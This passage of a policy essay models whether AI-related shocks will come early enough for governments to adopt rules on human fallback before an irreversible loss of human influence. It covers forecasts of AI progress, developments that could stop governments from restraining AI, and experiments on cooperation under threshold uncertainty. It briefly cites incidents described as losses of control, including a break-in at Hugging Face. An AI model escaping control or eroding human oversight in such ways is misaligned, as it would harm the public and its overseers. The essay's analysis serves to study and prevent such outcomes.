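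For AI, the review would therefore need evidence gathered before the meeting. In the imaginary crash, governments could require the central banks to run the markets for a day without their new system before asking to renew it. If people coped, the members could renew the system knowing they could still remove it. If they didn't, that would be a strong reason to train more staff, and the members might renew the system for six months instead of five years. Sahoo's protected budgets would help, since a finance minister dealing with the next crisis will be tempted to take the training money.

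Emergency powers and automated defences introduced in response to a shock should lapse by default, but the duty to keep a human fallback should continue unless governments vote to end it. If all the measures expired on the same day, that duty would end just as people were forgetting why they wanted it.

Wider participation is meant to stop a few governments and companies from writing the rules for themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that countries such as India, Singapore, Switzerland and the Netherlands can offer neutral places to meet, cast deciding votes and in some cases control parts of the supply chain. They also want poorer countries to get help preparing, so that those countries have a say in the outcome. Unions and patients' groups could reasonably ask for seats too, because they would notice the loss of human staff sooner than a foreign ministry.

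More participants would slow negotiation, as the talks on the Pandemic Agreement have shown. One compromise is to let a small group act in the first weeks and make its measures expire unless a larger meeting approves them. The small group would have to include the countries where the AI companies are based. The larger meeting could include the countries whose banks, hospitals and ministries depend on those companies, and which cannot shut the AI systems down themselves.

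## Whether the opening would come early enough

In the imaginary crash of March 2029, twenty countries adopted rules on human fallback while they still had people who could value bonds and teach others to do it. If the same crash came in 2045, those people might have retired, and finance ministers might ask an AI system whether to hire replacements. Diplomats could propose the same draft agreement, but it would protect much less.

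A shock therefore has to come early enough for governments to recognise what it reveals and get rules responding to it working before the point of no return. If governments signed a treaty a year before that point but only began enforcing it two years after that point, it would be too late.

### A simple model

Some arithmetic shows how the dates interact. The numbers are purely illustrative, so the results aren't forecasts. The model has four inputs:

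- r(t) is the average number of shocks per year, t years from now.
- p(t) is the chance that governments recognise a shock at that time and start making suitable rules because of it.
- L is the number of years until the point of no return.
- R is the response time, from a shock to rules that take effect.

A shock that arrives after year L − R is too late. If shocks arrive independently, the chance of at least one timely opening is

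1 − exp(−∫ r(t) p(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to L − R.

The integral is the average number of usable shocks that arrive in time. When independent events average m over some period, the chance that none happens is e⁻ᵐ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ.

Suppose shocks begin at a rate of one every twenty years and become more frequent as people rely more on AI, so that r = 0.05 + 0.02t. After ten years, a shock comes about every four years. Suppose also that governments use one in five (p = 0.2). If the point of no return is 15 years away and rules take four years, only shocks in the first 11 years count. The average number of shocks in that period is 0.05 × 11 + 0.01 × 11² = 1.76, of which about 0.35 are usable. The chance of at least one timely opening is 1 − e^−0.35, or about 30%.

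| Years to the point of no return (L) | Response time in years (R) | Average number of shocks in time | Chance of a timely opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 1.76 | 30% |
| 15 | 1 | 2.66 | 41% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.36 | 7% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.84 | 15% |

Cutting the response time from four years to one doubles the chance with an eight-year deadline, but raises it by only about a third with a 15-year deadline. Four years is optimistic for strict rules. If they took ten and a half years, as the rules on nuclear plant safety did after Chernobyl, the chance would be about 8% with the 15-year deadline and zero with the eight-year one.

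A standby agreement would reduce only the part of R that governments spend on drafting. They also need people and legal powers to carry out what they agree. In the small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, raters judged that unless governments prepared beforehand, most of the abilities they needed would not be ready in time. The gap was wider for loss of control and concentrated power than for biological attacks and cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do some of the work.

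### More shocks, but less ability to use them

Many shocks would come too late even if governments' ability to use them did not decline. With the 15-year deadline, an average of three shocks happen before the point of no return, about 1.2 of them in the last four years.

Governments would probably become less able to respond to shocks over time. The reliance on AI that makes shocks more likely also leaves fewer engineers who can explain a failure, fewer officials who could run an alternative, and fewer workers whose anger ministers have to take seriously. The model can include this decline by letting p fall linearly from 0.3 today to zero at the point of no return, so that p = 0.3(1 − t/15). With a response time of four years, the chance of a timely opening is then about 25%, compared with 41% if p stayed at 0.3.

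The rate of usable shocks, r times p, now rises until a little after year six and then falls. It starts low because shocks are rare, and it falls later because governments fail to use a growing share of them, even though shocks are more common by then. Under these assumptions, anyone drafting an agreement would want to finish it well before year six.

Voters have become more worried about AI, and officials learn from each incident, so p could rise for several years before the loss of skills and leverage lowers it. That would make the middle years more promising, but it wouldn't help with shocks near the end.

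### What the model leaves out

The model treats shocks as independent, but they wouldn't be. Suppose the major governments are equally likely to be willing or unwilling to cooperate, and p is 0.4 for every shock if they are willing and zero if they aren't. The average p is still 0.2, but the chance of a timely opening in the first row of the table falls from 30% to 25%, because further shocks can't help if governments always refuse. Numbing would lower the chance further.

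Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. In the model, a shock either leads to adequate rules or achieves nothing, but a modest national reform could reverse some of the damage and delay the point of no return. If yearly drills at banks and power companies moved that point from eight years away to twelve, the chance of a timely opening would rise from 7% to 19%, even if the drills never led to a treaty.

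Governments can also act without a shock, as Washington and Beijing did when they set up their channel for AI incidents. If governments had a 3% chance each year of starting to make adequate rules for reasons other than a shock, the chance of success in the first row would rise from 30% to 49%. This adds almost as much as all the shocks together because the 3% chance applies from the first year, when shocks are still rare.

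### AI's pace against forecasts

The deadline depends partly on how fast AI improves, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated its pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

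| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by the research group METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
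| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a different set of forecasts and finds that the median forecast was mostly close. Those forecasters expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, which they underestimated by 20 percentage points. Forecasting a familiar test one year ahead may be easier than forecasting when AI will do something new.

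In the model, faster AI progress lowers the chance of a timely opening, even though it brings shocks sooner. If AI development and its shocks ran twice as fast while diplomats worked at their usual speed, society would go through eight years' worth of change during a four-year negotiation, which has the same effect as doubling the response time. The 15-year deadline would arrive in seven and a half years, and the chance of a timely opening would fall from 30% to 15%.

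But people lose influence when firms, ministries and armies hand work over to AI, not when a model does well in a maths test, and those organisations have habits, contracts and laws that slow them down. Forecasters predicted this adoption more accurately than they predicted test scores. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. As Todd points out, most of them also correctly predicted no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The evidence is a reason to bring the deadline forward, though probably by much less than the test scores alone would suggest.

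### The case for early openings

New systems fail often, and they do so while people can still manage without them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes two incidents from July 2026 as losses of control: the break-in at Hugging Face and a security incident that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded. Neither hit a society that depended on the AI systems involved, so legislators, engineers and journalists could do their jobs without them the next morning.

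The opening is more likely to come early enough because people rely on AI for less than it can do. If capable agents exist several years before governments hand essential services to them, they could cause incidents in that period that alarm people but do fairly little damage. Rules would also be easier to pass early, because a bank can keep its bond traders for less than it would cost to replace them after dismissing them.

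One reply is that frequent small failures don't make good focusing events. A more serious problem is that early incidents reveal little about disempowerment, because not much of it has happened yet. An inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in could find a badly configured test but not a missing generation of experts, so it would tend to recommend safer tests.

Governments could still use an early incident to pass rules with wider effects. After a break-in, politicians could require companies to keep staff who can run the affected service by hand. They could add this rule to the response to the break-in, much as the EU added its ban on nudification tools to a bill that already existed for other reasons. But someone would have to propose the rule, and early on it would look expensive because nobody would yet have the problem it was meant to solve.

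### The case for late openings

The first large failure may come only after AI has become reliable enough for people to depend on it, as with the 48-hour blackout in the electricity example.

By then, restricting AI would be painful. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, Barnett (2026) expects the immediate downsides of restraint to become more obvious as AI enters the economy, the armed forces and daily life, even if the risks of continuing are larger. Investors will have put money into projects that assume further progress. Many people may like what AI does for them, such as providing a new medical treatment or a companion to talk to, and their governments would face popular opposition to any limits.

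Meanwhile, the people most likely to demand limits on AI may have lost their bargaining power. A bank workers' union with 100,000 members can close branches across a country for a day. If banks leave vacancies unfilled for fifteen years, the union might shrink to 8,000 members, and customers might not notice a strike.

People may also be slow to recognize a warning shot. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that early ones could be hard to identify, while the economic and strategic incentives to use more advanced systems grow. Hidden harms take even longer to recognize. The Australian, Dutch and British scandals over automated administration took about four to 24 years to break. If a ministry began in 2027 to approve AI recommendations without reading them, and the public found out after a similar delay, the scandal would break between about 2031 and 2051.

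However, a late shock would affect more people, and dependence could make them angrier instead of more passive. People can also regain lost skills. During the Second World War, the United States trained millions of people for unfamiliar factory and military jobs within a few years. But the country had experienced workers to teach them and a government that badly needed their labour, and a society far into gradual disempowerment might have neither.

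Openings will probably come early, but mostly for action on AI systems that misbehave, not on the loss of human ability. The shocks of the next few years are likely to involve such misbehavior, which people can see and which will happen while institutions are still strong. Shocks that reveal a loss of human ability can come only after some of that ability is gone. How many of them come in time depends on when the loss becomes irreversible, which may happen gradually rather than at a single point.

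### Whether there is a point of no return

Influence might instead become steadily harder to recover, with no single date on which recovery becomes impossible. It would also disappear unevenly. A country might lose the ability to run its payment system by hand in year six and regain it after two years of training, but lose the ability to vote out an unwanted policy only much later. On this view, the point of no return comes when the last practical means of recovery is lost, and it could pass unnoticed.

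Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become "effectively irreversible", but they list where any thresholds lie as an open research question. They suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of national income as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. Nobody knows a critical value for any of these.

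Barnett divides the problem into parts. He lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI, and judges how easily they could reverse each one:

- He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so people can copy them easily, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.
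- He considers six difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI and the spread of chips that governments can't track.
- He considers four reversible, including AI companies' political influence and governments' refusal to accept inspections.

Better algorithms, one of the five, reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by an estimated factor of three to sixty each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 after four years of negotiation. An agreement drafted for inspectors to monitor a few enormous data centres would have to cover a great many ordinary ones by the time it took effect.

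This list is useful, but it covers governments' power over AI developers, which a government could keep while its citizens lost their own power. Kulveit's group would probably also dispute that company influence is reversible, since in their account money buys political influence that brings in more money. The regime Barnett describes would ideally let people keep using existing AI systems, which would make restraint cheaper and more popular but leave people just as dependent on those systems as before.

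Dated estimates are rare and reflect personal judgment. Kulveit and colleagues quote one from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch placed most of that probability, 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040. If the point of no return fell in that range, L would be between about three and 14 years. At the lower end, a four-year response to any shock would come too late.

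Barnett concludes that no reliable indicator will appear before a point of no return, so governments should act early. Barnett and Scher want the means of halting AI development in place before there is the political will to use them. This is a good argument for cheap measures such as tracking chips. It is a weaker argument for requiring banks and ministries to pay for human staff every year, which would cost a great deal if the point of no return is fifty years away or doesn't exist.

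Official planning can delay a response further. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead. If the point of no return were eight years away and a response took four years, the government would need to start by year four, but the risk would not enter the assessment until year six.

### Cooperation when nobody knows where the line is

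Uncertainty about a threshold also makes governments less likely to cooperate, at least if they behave like the students in a series of climate experiments. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes the experiments, which put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15.

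Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while the others knew only a range in which every value was equally likely. Students announced how much they intended to give, then decided how much to give. They played the real game once, after five practice rounds.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
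| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one group reduced its risk by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed when the range widened from 10 chips to 20 because keeping back a chip became profitable. If everyone is giving enough to reach the top of the range, a student who keeps back a €1 chip saves €1 and loses the 5-cent payment, for a gain of 95 cents. With a range of 10 chips, keeping one back also raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which costs €1.50 on average, so the student is better off giving it. With a range of 20, the chance rises by only 5 percentage points, which costs 75 cents on average, so the student is better off keeping it. The gain and the average loss are equal at a range of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

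Everyone ended up worse off by acting selfishly. Even with the widest range, each member of a group would have finished with €30 if everyone had bought every chip, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

Earlier research found that uncertainty about how bad the loss would be did not have this effect. If that carries over to AI, governments could disagree about how terrible disempowerment would be and still cooperate, but disagreement about how close it is would be much more damaging. Governments also know far less than the students did. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, which is the position governments are in. It helped when players signaled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

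A shock might act as a warning that narrows the range in which a threshold could lie. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could give up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance.

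Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning about where the threshold lay. Groups given a vague range, $84 to $156, did no better and had a 38% chance of reaching it. A precise range, $108 to $132, raised the chance to 61%. With ten groups in each condition, this improvement could be luck, but the precise warning clearly increased what people gave in the second half. Only two of the ten groups that received it gave the $132 that would have made them safe. That total needed $22 from each player, who typically gave about $20.

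Most AI shocks would resemble the vague warning. Governments would learn from a market crash that relying on AI is dangerous, but not how many more years they could safely continue. A failed drill that showed exactly which banks could no longer operate by hand would be a more precise warning. Precise warnings also tend to come late, because the surest way to find a threshold is to get close to it. Barrett and Dannenberg make the same point about the climate, where there may be little left to do except adapt by the time a warning arrives.

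The experiments involved small groups playing for small sums, and everyone lost equally when a group failed. Governments may not expect to lose equally, since some leaders might gain from a public with less influence. So governments would, if anything, behave worse than the players did.

If fear of a hidden line doesn't persuade governments to cooperate, an agreement can give them another reason. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with countries outside it, so a government loses trade by staying out, whatever it thinks about the ozone layer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that an AI race needs a similar change in incentives. In its model, a disaster hurts the winner and the loser equally. If winning is worth 10 points more than losing, it is still worth 10 points more after a warning shot convinces both sides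 that they would each lose 1,000 points in a disaster instead of 100. A warning shot could even speed up the race if each side believes its own AI is safer than its rival's.

Rules on human fallback could borrow the Montreal approach. Members could allow only banks that had passed a yearly drill without AI to connect to their payment systems. A bank elsewhere would then have a reason to keep its staff, even if its government thought the point of no return was a myth. This would work only while the members still had markets that other countries needed and enough trained people to pass the drill themselves.
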